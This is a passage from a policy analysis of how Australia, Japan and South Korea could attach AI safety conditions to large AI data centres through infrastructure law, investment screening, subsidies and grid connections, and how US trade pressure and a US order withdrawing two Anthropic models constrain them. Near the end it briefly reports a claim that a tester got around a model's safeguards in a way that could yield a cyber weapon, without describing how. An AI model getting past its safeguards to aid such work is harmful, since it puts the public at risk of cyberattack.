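Western Downs shows how different the two measures can be. If each chip and its share of the other equipment drew 1.44 kilowatts, the campus could power a million chips. At 500 trillion useful operations a second per chip, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 56 hours. Anthropic could in principle train a new model there every two days and keep each one below the Korean threshold.

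A threshold of 100 megawatts for each operator would cover Western Downs and the planned sites in Osaka and Ulsan. South Korea already uses floor area and power supply to decide which large data centres its disaster-management rules cover. It extended the rules to them after a fire at a data centre in 2022 cut off Kakao's messaging service. A government would need to add up all the sites that one company uses, or a developer could avoid the threshold by renting several sites of 90 megawatts. Power is also an imperfect measure, since newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

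Many large sites do ordinary work, such as storing photographs or streaming video, so size alone shouldn't lead to heavy duties. Operators of sites above a size threshold could have to register, name their main AI tenants and provide an emergency contact. The regulator could then ask those tenants about their models and impose stricter duties where tests showed dangerous abilities. Tests are a better guide to danger than the amount of computing used, but a finished model can't be tested before it is trained, so the regulator would use the site threshold to decide where to look until then.

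### The amendments compared

| Law | What it covers now | What would have to change | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act | Equipment for essential services | A sector for large AI clusters, a wider definition of critical facility, and a legal test that includes theft and harm to outsiders | The Diet, with details from the Cabinet and a ministry |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Sites that mainly serve government or handle critical infrastructure data | Large AI clusters as critical assets, duties about harm by models, and a narrower exemption for Strategic providers | The minister for adding assets; Parliament for the rest |
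| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Very capable models above 10²⁶ training operations | A lower threshold, duties that include internal models and cluster operators, and larger fines | The government, by decree, for the threshold; the National Assembly for the rest |

South Korea could make the quickest change, because a new decree could lower the training-compute threshold without a vote in the National Assembly. The decree could not easily replace training compute with another measure, since the Act itself bases the duty on compute. A lower threshold would also give officials no new powers over the Ulsan site.

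Australia could add requirements for data-centre sites by ministerial rule. The existing duties would help protect model weights and identify the operator, and the law planned for 2027 could cover the models. The site duties and the law would work better together, because the developer can explain what a model did and the site operator can confirm when its servers were running or cut off.

Japan would have to change its law the most, because an AI rule would have to bind companies that supply nobody in Japan. Adding a separate chapter for AI clusters may be simpler than stretching the definition of an essential service. The review clause already requires the government to consider new measures, and the bill planned for 2027 is an early opportunity to propose one.

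## Adding AI conditions through investment approval and subsidies

New laws can take years, but governments already help decide which data centres get built. A company may need a subsidy, a grid connection or approval for a foreign investment, and a government can ask it to accept AI conditions in return. The government can do this before the site's design is finished, and even if the company never sells it anything.

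### Australia's foreign investment power

In Australia, the Treasurer can prohibit a foreign investment or attach conditions to it, on the advice of the Foreign Investment Review Board. The government's *Australia's Foreign Investment Policy* (2026) describes a "negative test", under which a proposal goes ahead unless it is contrary to the national interest or, for some investments, to national security. The government approves the overwhelming majority of proposals.

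The conditions have to serve the same test. A requirement to protect model weights would fit easily, because a hostile state could use stolen weights against Australia. Requiring a company that wants to buy land in Queensland to report what its models do in Texas would be harder to justify, although the national interest is broad enough to leave some room. The Treasurer's advisers are used to judging buyers, so they would need help from the AI Safety Institute to write and check such conditions.

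The Treasurer could also impose requirements on a site's tenants through its owner. For example, a condition on the purchase of a large site could require the owner to make every tenant leasing more than 50 megawatts agree to report any theft of model weights within 72 hours and let an independent assessor inspect its security. Because the owner would know about these terms before looking for tenants, including them would be much easier than adding them to a lease that a developer has already signed.

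The Hosting Certification Framework complements this power because the Treasurer reviews a buyer when it invests, while certification lets Home Affairs keep checking the provider afterwards, including through its approval of Relevant Changes. A foreign fund that wants to buy a certified provider may need both approvals. The Treasurer can block the sale, whereas Home Affairs can only withdraw the government's business and claim its exit costs. A&O Shearman's *Data centre projects in Australia*, a law firm's guide, discusses the two systems together in its advice to foreign investors.

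The Treasurer's power also covers sites without government customers, such as Western Downs. Its Singaporean developer, Zerra DC, would normally need approval to acquire the site.

### The March 2026 expectations

On 23 March 2026, the government published five expectations for new and expanded data centres. They cover co-location sites (where several customers rent space), hyperscale sites and large AI clusters, but not small facilities or those that a business runs on its own premises. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) lists them:

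1. **National interest.** Operators should protect sensitive data, prepare for threats, and limit physical and digital access to people with a right to it.
2. **Energy.** They should secure new clean generation or storage to offset their demand, and pay their share of the cost of power lines.
3. **Water.** They should use water efficiently, avoid drinking water where possible, and report their use.
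4. **Jobs.** They should create secure, well-paid work and train Australian staff.
5. **Research and local capability.** Companies that provide large amounts of computing should offer it on favourable terms to start-ups, small innovative businesses, researchers and not-for-profits. They should also base engineers and researchers in Australia.

The expectations are not law. The Commonwealth gives priority in its own regulatory assessments to projects that meet them, but not to energy-intensive projects that fall well short. A developer that ignored all five could still get permission but would have to wait longer.

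None of the five expectations mentions testing models, reporting AI incidents or halting training. *Great expectations*, the law firm Clayton Utz's analysis of the policy (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), says the focus appears to be on the infrastructure and not on what runs on it. The first expectation would still help to protect model weights, since a site that limits access is harder to steal from. The fifth could give universities computing power for safety research, although nothing reserves it for that purpose.

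Priority is also a limited reward. State governments control development approvals, as Mansour and colleagues point out, so a fast federal decision doesn't help a project that is held up at the state level. Companies can't easily tell how to earn priority. An industry group, Data Centres Australia, complained that the government had not explained how it would assess alignment or what criteria it would use, according to w.media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres*.

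### How Australia has used the expectations since

The Commonwealth does not appear to have published any decision that raised or lowered a project's priority because of the expectations. Astris Law's *The $51.9 Billion Priority List* (2026) reports that 15 data-centre projects worth A$51.9 billion won priority within days of the expectations' release. This was probably not a first use of them, because the list is almost certainly the one of 15 projects that a New South Wales authority approved in March, mentioned in Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia*. The list was the state's, not the Commonwealth's, and the state could hardly have assessed 15 projects against a policy that was a few days old.

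The expectations have had more effect as a draft for binding rules. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced Australian Standards for AI that would build on them, in *AI in Australia's interests*. Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* describes a single framework with faster approvals and a simpler way to verify compliance with energy, water, safety and other requirements. State and territory leaders backed the plan on 26 August, and the Commonwealth intends to legislate in early 2027.

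The leaders' statement also mentioned conditions "associated with delivering AI training". *Nine governments, one rulebook* (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers could not tell at the time what this meant. The government's September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026), deals with AI training separately from the requirements for large data centres. Its headings cover security and safety, local research and skills, and support for writers, musicians, artists and journalists.

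According to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026), the framework would apply to commercial data centres of 30 megawatts or more and to anyone who trains AI on a large scale in Australia. Companies that train models would have to meet safety and security baselines and report defined AI incidents to the federal government. The proposal grew within about six months from a policy that had no AI safety terms.

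On 10 November, the government also proposed six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), they would have to undergo independent evaluation, report incidents, publish their safety and security frameworks, manage serious risks from their models, secure models throughout development and use, and keep up with revised standards. The government has not set a date for the bill. If the data-centre standards arrive before it does, a developer could first have to show any of this to an Australian official when a new site is up for approval.

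The power grid may be the strongest means of enforcement. Mansour, Webb and colleagues expect governments to make compliance with the energy rules a condition of the agreements that connect large sites to the transmission network. The New South Wales network company has already done this for several of the proposed obligations. A government could enforce an AI condition the same way, by refusing to connect a large cluster until its developer has filed a security plan. The network company could not judge the plan itself, but it would only need confirmation from the AI regulator.

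### Japan's cloud subsidies

Japan pays companies to build up the supply of products it considers critical. In December 2022, the Cabinet designated 11 of them under the Economic Security Promotion Act, including semiconductors, fertiliser and "cloud programs", the software that underlies cloud services. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *Data Centers, Cloud, and IoT in Japan's Economic Security, from Primary Sources* that the cloud support aims to reduce Japan's heavy dependence on foreign hyperscalers. The government can support a company with grants, long-term low-interest loans, share purchases or credit guarantees.

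By July 2026, ministries had approved 151 plans across all the critical products. The government had set aside about 2.56 trillion yen, and the approved grants could reach about 1.68 trillion yen (about $10.6 billion). Only a small part of this support goes to cloud, but that part has funded AI chips as well as software. In April 2024, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry promised five Japanese companies up to 72.5 billion yen for AI computing, including up to 50.1 billion yen for Sakura Internet, a domestic cloud provider.

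A company that wants support submits a plan to the minister responsible for the product. If the minister approves the plan, the company has to carry it out and report on it every year, and the minister can withdraw approval if it doesn't. These duties are meant to maintain supply. However, the ministry writes the policy for each product, so it probably wouldn't need a new law from the Diet to require operators of subsidised AI clusters to protect model weights, keep records of large training runs or reserve some computing capacity for safety researchers.

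Conditions on Japan's subsidies would do little to reach foreign AI developers, because the money goes to domestic providers to reduce the country's need for foreign ones. A condition on Sakura Internet's grant, for example, would affect Anthropic only if Anthropic rented Sakura's chips. The government could also offer grants for foreign developers' sites, but they would have to be large to influence those developers. A grant the size of Sakura's would cover about 5% of the planned construction cost in Osaka, excluding servers.

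Subsidies have more influence over a company that also wants government customers. In March 2026, Sakura began providing a production service for the Government Cloud, the shared system that Japanese agencies use. If Sakura ignored a condition attached to a grant, it would risk losing both the grant and the government's business.

### Japan's 2026 change to investment screening

Japan reviews foreign investments separately, under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In sensitive sectors such as telecommunications, semiconductors and cybersecurity, a foreign investor may have to notify the government before it buys shares. A reform in 2019 lowered the threshold for listed companies from 10% of the shares to 1%. Filings then rose from roughly 500 a year to more than 2,000, which overloaded the officials who review them, according to Japan.co.jp's *Japan’s CFIUS Moment* (2026). (CFIUS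 is the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States.)

The 2026 amendments make three main changes:

- Officials can look at indirect acquisitions, in which a foreign buyer takes over an overseas parent that controls a sensitive Japanese company.
- They can intervene after a deal that needed no prior notification, by requiring measures to reduce the risk or, in serious cases, a sale of the shares. The proposals allowed this for up to five years.
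- The finance, trade, defence and foreign ministries and the prime minister's office will coordinate their reviews more closely.

The first change addresses a weakness in Japan's infrastructure screening, which requires suppliers to name only their direct owners. If a foreign fund bought the American parent of a Japanese cloud company, the government could now learn of the purchase through the investment rules, even though it might not through the infrastructure rules.

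The power to intervene later would suit AI, since a site's risks may become clear only when a developer starts using it. But the power would still apply only to investments. Officials could review Mubadala's possible stake in the Akita data centre if the company it bought into belonged to a designated sector. Anthropic's plan to rent space in Osaka from NTT Data does not involve buying shares in NTT Data, so the new powers would give officials little control over the lease.

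### South Korea's incentives

South Korea mostly competes for AI data centres with tax relief and faster permits. In 2025, it added AI to the national strategic technologies in its Restriction of Special Taxation Act. Large companies can deduct 15% of qualifying investment in these technologies from their tax. If all of SK's planned 7 trillion won investment in Ulsan qualified, the credit would be 1.05 trillion won (about $780 million). The real figure would be lower because land and ordinary buildings don't normally count. But even a tenth of the full credit would be 3,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act, so the threat of losing the credit could influence a company far more than the fine does.

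The credit depends on what a company buys, and the government does not appear to have attached AI safety terms to it. In 2025, members of the National Assembly began introducing bills for a special act on AI data centres. The bills were mainly meant to speed up permits and relax rules on power supply, in line with President Lee's wish for speed.

The government already has a checkpoint in power supply. Under the Special Act on Promotion of Distributed Energy, a new site that will use 10 megawatts or more generally needs an assessment of its effect on the grid. If lawmakers exempt AI data centres, they could ask for something in return, such as a register of tenants and an emergency contact at each one. An unconditional exemption would give up one of the few occasions when a developer needs the state's permission.

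South Korea already expects computing access from some projects it supports, such as NHN Cloud's cluster in Seoul. The government can therefore link support to how a company uses its chips, though a foreign developer that pays for its own cluster has less reason to accept such terms.

### Before and after the money is spent

A company can still choose another country before it starts building, which limits what any host country can demand. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has warned that trying to legislate against every risk could mean Australia loses the investment altogether. Australian states also compete with each other, according to Mallesons, which reports that Victoria recently approved a A$1 billion hyperscale project in 75 days. A condition that costs little compared with a delay of several months will probably survive this competition, but a state that imposed an expensive condition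 alone could lose the project to its neighbour.

Once the site is running, the company can't easily leave. But by then the government has given the approval or paid the grant, so it has nothing left to withhold unless it kept a power to act later.

| Lever | Who accepts the conditions | What the government can still do later |
|---|---|---|
| Australian investment approval | The foreign investor | Enforce the conditions and, in limited cases, reopen the approval |
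| Grid connection | The site's operator | Enforce the connection agreement, or refuse to connect the next stage |
| Japanese cloud grant | The subsidised provider | Check yearly reports and withdraw approval of the plan |
| Japanese investment screening | The foreign investor | Intervene in some high-risk deals |
| Korean tax credit | The company that buys the equipment | Refuse credits for later investments |

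Since 2021, Australia's Treasurer has been able to reopen an approval as a last resort on national security grounds, for example if an investor gave misleading information or its activities have changed materially. A switch from running finished models to training much more powerful ones might qualify. It would be safer for the original conditions to require the developer to tell the government before making that switch.

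Governments can also provide what they promise developers in stages. Suppose Japan offers a developer 10 billion yen for a cluster. If the ministry pays everything when the site opens, afterwards it can only try to recover the money. If it pays 2 billion yen a year for five years, the developer still has 8 billion to lose after the first payment, but only 2 billion after the fourth. A condition that costs the developer 3 billion yen would therefore be worth accepting until the fourth payment, but not after it.

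Companies build large sites in stages, which gives governments further opportunities to set conditions. If each of the four buildings at Western Downs needed its own grid approval, Anthropic would have a reason to keep its promises at the first building while it waited for approval of the other three.

### When the developer is only a tenant

The company that receives an approval or a grant often owns the site but does not control the models. At Eastern Creek, OpenAI is a customer of NEXTDC, an Australian company, so there may be no foreign purchase for the Treasurer to review. At Western Downs, the Treasurer could put conditions on Zerra DC, but Anthropic has already signed its lease, so Zerra may find it difficult to add new duties to it.

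Under Australian foreign investment law, a lease likely to last more than five years can count as an interest in land, and a foreign tenant may need its own approval if the value is high enough. This could apply to an AI developer that rents whole buildings, but probably not to one that buys computing by the hour or rents racks in someone else's data hall.

Contracts could extend some of the duties to data-centre customers. A&O Shearman tells customers to expect contractual commitments on power, transparency and security that reflect the March expectations. If AI conditions became part of the mandatory standards, landlords would have a similar reason to pass them on to tenants, because a tenant's breach could put the landlord's approval at risk.

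The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes a permit that would give AI developers themselves something to lose. Companies that train AI in Australia could apply for the permit, which would protect them from copyright claims over their training and help them get power sooner. In return, they would pay a fee, let Australian rights holders opt out, and comply with the data-centre expectations and other national-interest conditions. These other conditions could include security tests and incident reports. A developer would need the permit for as long as it trained models in Australia, whoever owned the building, so the government would keep its influence after construction. The government would lose that influence if the developer moved its training abroad and used the Australian site only to run finished models.

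## Trade commitments and pressure from the United States

Most of the companies that run frontier AI compute are American, so imposing conditions on them can lead to a trade dispute. Australia, Japan and South Korea have all promised the United States equal treatment for its companies, and all three export goods on which it can raise tariffs. The treaties give the three governments considerable freedom to set AI conditions, but don't protect their countries from tariffs.

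### What the treaties promise

Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United States all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s Agreement on Government Procurement, which covers the agencies and services each government has listed. Members can't treat a locally established supplier worse than another because of its "degree of foreign affiliation or ownership". They must limit conditions for bidding to what is "essential" to show that a supplier can do the work, and their technical specifications must not create "unnecessary obstacles to international trade".

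Australia and South Korea have free trade agreements with the United States. Australia's has been in force since 2005. South Korea's, known as KORUS, took effect on 15 March 2012, according to the *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR). Japan has no full free trade agreement with the United States, but the two countries signed a Digital Trade Agreement in 2019.

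| Subject | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment in procurement | WTO agreement and free trade agreement | WTO agreement | WTO agreement and KORUS |
| Data localisation | No ban in the agreement with the US | No duty to use local computing facilities "as a condition for conducting business"; procurement excluded | The parties "shall endeavor to refrain" from unnecessary barriers to data flows |
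| Source code | No rule in the agreement with the US | No forced access as a condition of sale or use, with exceptions for regulators | No rule in KORUS |
| Security exception | Measures the government "considers necessary" | The same | The same, and a panel must accept the exception |

Australia and Japan accepted further rules on data and source code in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. The United States isn't a member, so it can't enforce them.

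The security exceptions in the three bilateral agreements are very broad, because the words "it considers necessary" leave the judgement mostly to the government that invokes them. The exceptions in the WTO agreements are narrower. The procurement agreement exempts purchases that are "indispensable for national security". The services agreement allows measures taken in a war "or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, under the matching clause in the goods agreement, that it could check whether such an emergency existed.

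### An ownership limit and a security inspection

A host country would probably break its equal-treatment commitments if it barred majority-foreign-owned companies from operating clusters above 100 megawatts. All three countries opened computer services to foreign companies under the WTO services agreement, which rules out caps on foreign shareholding in an opened sector unless the country listed them beforehand. Lawyers could dispute whether a company that only trains its own models is supplying a service. If the host instead applied the limit to government suppliers, the limit would conflict with the procurement rule on foreign ownership.

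The host would then need a security exception. The exception might succeed legally, particularly under KORUS, but the host would have to explain why American owners threaten its security when much of its government runs on American clouds. Australia has avoided this problem so far because, when certifying providers, it assesses whether their owners are low-risk and sets no fixed limit on foreign ownership.

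An inspection requirement is much easier to defend under trade commitments. For example, the host country could require every cluster above 100 megawatts to let an accredited assessor check that outsiders can't copy the model weights. This rule would treat domestic and foreign companies alike and wouldn't require anyone to keep data in the country.

Japan would also have to consider the source-code rule. Model weights probably don't count as source code, but the software that trains and runs the model does. The agreement lets a regulator demand code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" or similar purpose, with safeguards against disclosure. A routine check of every cluster may not count as specific. Japan could avoid the question by having assessors examine access logs and network plans and watch a test attack instead of demanding code.

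If the inspection is a condition of selling to the government, it must also relate to the purchase, which is harder to show for a research cluster the agency never uses.

Canada invoked a security exception for every stage of its purchase of sovereign cloud services, so that nothing in its free trade agreements would prevent it from favouring certain suppliers, The Logic reported. Invoking the exception might have won Canada a legal case, but the United States still listed the plan as a trade barrier.

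### The American complaint about Korea

American companies have objected to South Korea's cloud certification for years. In its letter *Updated Concerns Regarding Korea’s Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP)* (2026), BSA, a trade association for business software companies, asked the US Trade Representative to obtain "explicit and enforceable commitments" from Korea. BSA mentioned Korea's duties under the US-Korea free trade agreement (KORUS) and the WTO agreements but cited no particular clause. Its request for new commitments suggests it didn't expect the existing ones to be enough.

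Digital services came up late in the 2025 trade talks. KEI's *What the U.S.-South Korea Summit Means for Investment and Trade* noted that the tariff deal Korea reached that summer did not cover them, unlike the American deal with the European Union. Around the time of the August summit, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital laws he considered harmful to American technology companies.

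The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), published in November, commits the United States and South Korea to ensuring that American companies face no discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital services policy, including network usage fees and platform rules. Neither the fact sheet nor the summary in USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade* names cloud certification, though the commitment's wording is broad enough to include it.

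On 31 March 2026, USTR (2026) sent its annual report on trade barriers to the President and Congress. The Korean chapter was three pages longer than the previous year's, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*, and included a new section on AI infrastructure. USTR complained that in May 2025 the science ministry had let only Korean companies bid to supply AI chips and cloud services. It also objected to Korea's encryption rules and reported American companies' fears that the new data classification would still require physical separation for most government data.

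Three weeks later, Korea announced that the intelligence service would take over cloud verification. The draft that would let a provider run its control plane from abroad followed in September. On 17 November, CCIA (2026), an American trade association for computer and communications companies, listed limits on access to the public-sector cloud market among the remaining impediments.

The risk of tariffs also remains. In July, the Korean government said that Washington would respect the deal's 15% tariff cap when it imposed new duties under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices (The Korea Times, *Korea says US to honor 15% tariff cap*, 2026). In late November, the United States proposed further tariffs, citing Korea's industrial policies, and Seoul replied that it planned no drastic changes to them (Jie, *Korea stands by industrial policy after US tariff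 proposal*, 2026).

Tariffs let the United States link a small dispute, such as one over cloud security rules, to a much larger one over goods trade. South Korea exports roughly $120 billion of goods to the United States a year, so each extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would add about $1.2 billion in duties. A Korean official who defends a cloud security rule therefore has to persuade colleagues who are worried about car and steel exports.

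### Did the pressure cause the loosening?

The draft meets some of BSA's requests and ignores others.

| What BSA asked for in February 2026 | The draft of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| An end to physical separation for less sensitive systems | Ended for the control plane, kept for data |
| An end to the rule that data stay in Korea | Kept |
| An end to the rule that operating staff be in Korea | Staff may work abroad |
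| Acceptance of international encryption | Accepted |
| Acceptance of international certificates | Accepted for security equipment |
| More systems in the least sensitive group | Depends on how agencies classify their data |

The United States asked for changes, Korea made a general promise, and Korea later proposed some of those changes in a draft. The government does not appear to have published any document that connects the draft to the promise, so there is little public evidence of a link beyond the overlap and the timing.

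Korea had also started to loosen the rules before the 2025 talks, introducing the low tier in January 2023. According to BSA, the intelligence service indicated in September 2024 that it would relax the encryption rules up to the middle tier, more than a year before the joint fact sheet. European companies also wanted a more open market. MLex's *South Korea urged to ease cloud security rules* (2025) reported that the European Chamber of Commerce in Korea had asked for most agencies to be put in lower grades.

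최's explanation for the draft, trade friction combined with AI demand, is plausible, though it is a reporter's and not the government's. American pressure probably influenced the draft's contents more than the decision to write one. Letting providers keep their control planes and engineers abroad mainly helps companies that already have them there, above all the American hyperscalers. AI demand alone would not have required this change, because Korean companies could have built more capacity under the old rules.

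BSA had expected the opposite, warning in February that giving the intelligence service sole authority would make the system more protectionist. It also complained that a new system would waste what American companies had spent on low-tier certificates. Korean companies made a similar complaint in August about what they had spent on separate control planes.

### Protecting companies or protecting data

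AWS, Microsoft and Google all hold low-tier certificates in Korea, but no foreign provider had reached the middle tier by the time of USTR's 2026 report. ITIF therefore exaggerates when it argues that Korea has designed a system in which only domestic companies can qualify, though the claim is much closer to the truth for the middle tier. BSA says the low tier is so narrow that it shuts American companies out of most public-sector work.

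Kim (2026), in *The United States Sets Its Sights on Korea’s AI Infrastructure*, defends certification and network separation as minimum safeguards for data held by public bodies and key national facilities. He also points out that the United States itself restricts foreign technology on security grounds, for example with its law on TikTok. In Asia Business Daily's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers*, a science ministry official says that specific circumstances led to the decision to limit the 2025 chip tender to Korean companies.

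Some of the rules are much easier to justify than others, though both sides treat them as a package. The encryption rule is the hardest to justify. USTR objected that Korea certified only two Korean algorithms for public bodies' network equipment, and not AES. A foreign company had to build a special product for Korea, and it's hard to see how this improved the country's security. Separate data servers and local staff also raise costs for foreign companies, but they make files safer and incidents easier to investigate.

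If a host sets AI conditions that only local products can satisfy, critics will call them protectionist, even if officials had good security reasons for them. Critics will find that charge difficult to make if a developer can meet the conditions by following an international standard.

### Why Australia and Japan drew less opposition

*The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026) lists every country whose rules on cloud services and data location USTR criticised in 2026. South Korea is listed for its certification, and Japan for its subsidies to domestic cloud companies, not for its screening of infrastructure equipment. Australia is not listed.

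The United States objects to many other Australian policies, including, according to Shepparton News, local-content quotas for streaming services, the social media ban for children under 16, medicine subsidies and rules on meat imports. Australia's good relations with Washington therefore can't explain why hosting certification has drawn no US criticism.

Two other explanations are that American companies could qualify and that the legal duty fell on domestic companies. Japan's subsidies are another useful case for comparing these explanations.

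| Measure | Can American companies take part? | Who has the main duty? | Listed by Geist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian hosting certification | Yes, at the highest level | The provider, including American ones | No |
| Japanese equipment screening | Yes, as suppliers | The Japanese operator | No |
| Japanese cloud subsidies | Largely excluded | The Japanese company that takes the money | Yes |
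| Korean cloud certification | Only at the lowest level | The provider, including American ones | Yes |

Market access fits the American response in all four cases. Whether the duties fall on domestic companies does not, because Australia's contract binds American providers directly and drew no complaint, while Japan's subsidies impose duties only on Japanese companies and did draw one. American companies seem to object less to a regime if they can meet its requirements and sell what they want to sell. Korea's low tier shows that certification alone isn't enough.

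Four cases are too few to settle the matter. Because Japan keeps screening outcomes private, some American grievances may never have become public. Korea also has strong domestic cloud companies that visibly gained from the rules, and it was already in disputes with the United States over platforms, maps and network fees.

The access explanation is mostly good news for AI conditions, because a developer can pass a security inspection or send an incident report without giving up the market. But few companies outside the United States and China train frontier models, so almost any size threshold would apply mainly to American companies. American industry already objects to a Korean platform bill, saying it targets American suppliers. A host country could reduce this problem by also applying its AI conditions to its own large developers and cloud companies, even those some way behind the frontier.

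Enforcement could also start a dispute. Several Korean regulators investigated Coupang, an American e-commerce company that operates mainly in Korea, after it reported a data breach in November 2025. In July 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives found Korea's regulatory practices discriminatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations*. Korea replied that its investigations followed domestic law and treated companies equally. If Australia fined OpenAI for reporting a breach late, it should be ready to show that it would have fined an Australian company the same amount.

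### When Washington withdraws the model

The American government also claims authority over the models themselves. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States too, including Anthropic's own employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

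David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed how serious the danger was. It said that a tester had found a narrow method that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

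The legal basis was also uncertain. The government didn't publish it, but Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely used its export control regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company by letter. These rules fit a model's weights better than any other part of it. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, and the rules have not traditionally covered foreign use of software that runs on American servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export controls unprecedented.

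Despite these doubts, customers lost access within hours. About two weeks later, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Other developers have since been more careful. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the US government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in early July. An executive order of 2 June had stated that its framework for reviewing new models created no licensing requirement. The administration finished that framework in August but has not published it.

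Moving the computers abroad would not necessarily put a model beyond US control. The letter that eased the restrictions referred to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, so the department claims authority over a model that is already overseas. If Anthropic ran the model in Osaka, it would still be an American company subject to US penalties. Japan could order it to keep the service running, but Anthropic would then have to break either Japanese or US law.

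A host country's safety conditions remain useful because most of them require a company to stop or report something. If Australia orders a halt at Western Downs, an American licence to export the model doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep running it there. Weight protection and incident reports also serve American interests. In effect, a model can run in Australia only if both governments allow it.

Conflict is more likely over sharing information. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. If the US government put frontier weights or the methods for protecting them on its export control list, Anthropic might need a licence before it could show them to an Australian inspector. An inspection that relies on logs and network plans would reduce this risk.

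Testing before release is more exposed to US restrictions. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it's still unclear whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could not let Australia's AI Safety Institute test a new model before launch, even if it had promised to. In that case, Australia would need an agreement with Washington as well as a contract clause.

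The host also has to plan for losing a model at short notice. An Australian hospital that used Fable 5 to sort referrals, for example, would have had to do the work by hand for 19 days if it had no replacement. A contract can require the developer to tell the customer about such an order immediately, if the law allows, and to help the customer move to another model. But a developer with 90 minutes to comply can't give much warning, and another American model could be subject to the same kind of order. An open model already installed on the hospital's own servers is a safer backup because no developer can switch it off remotely, though it may do the job less well.

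American companies also have a reason to want Washington to use this power rarely. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the government could disable it. A host about to sign for a large cluster can use that worry as leverage to ask both the developer and the American government for a written procedure, with notice periods and exemptions for hospitals and other essential services.
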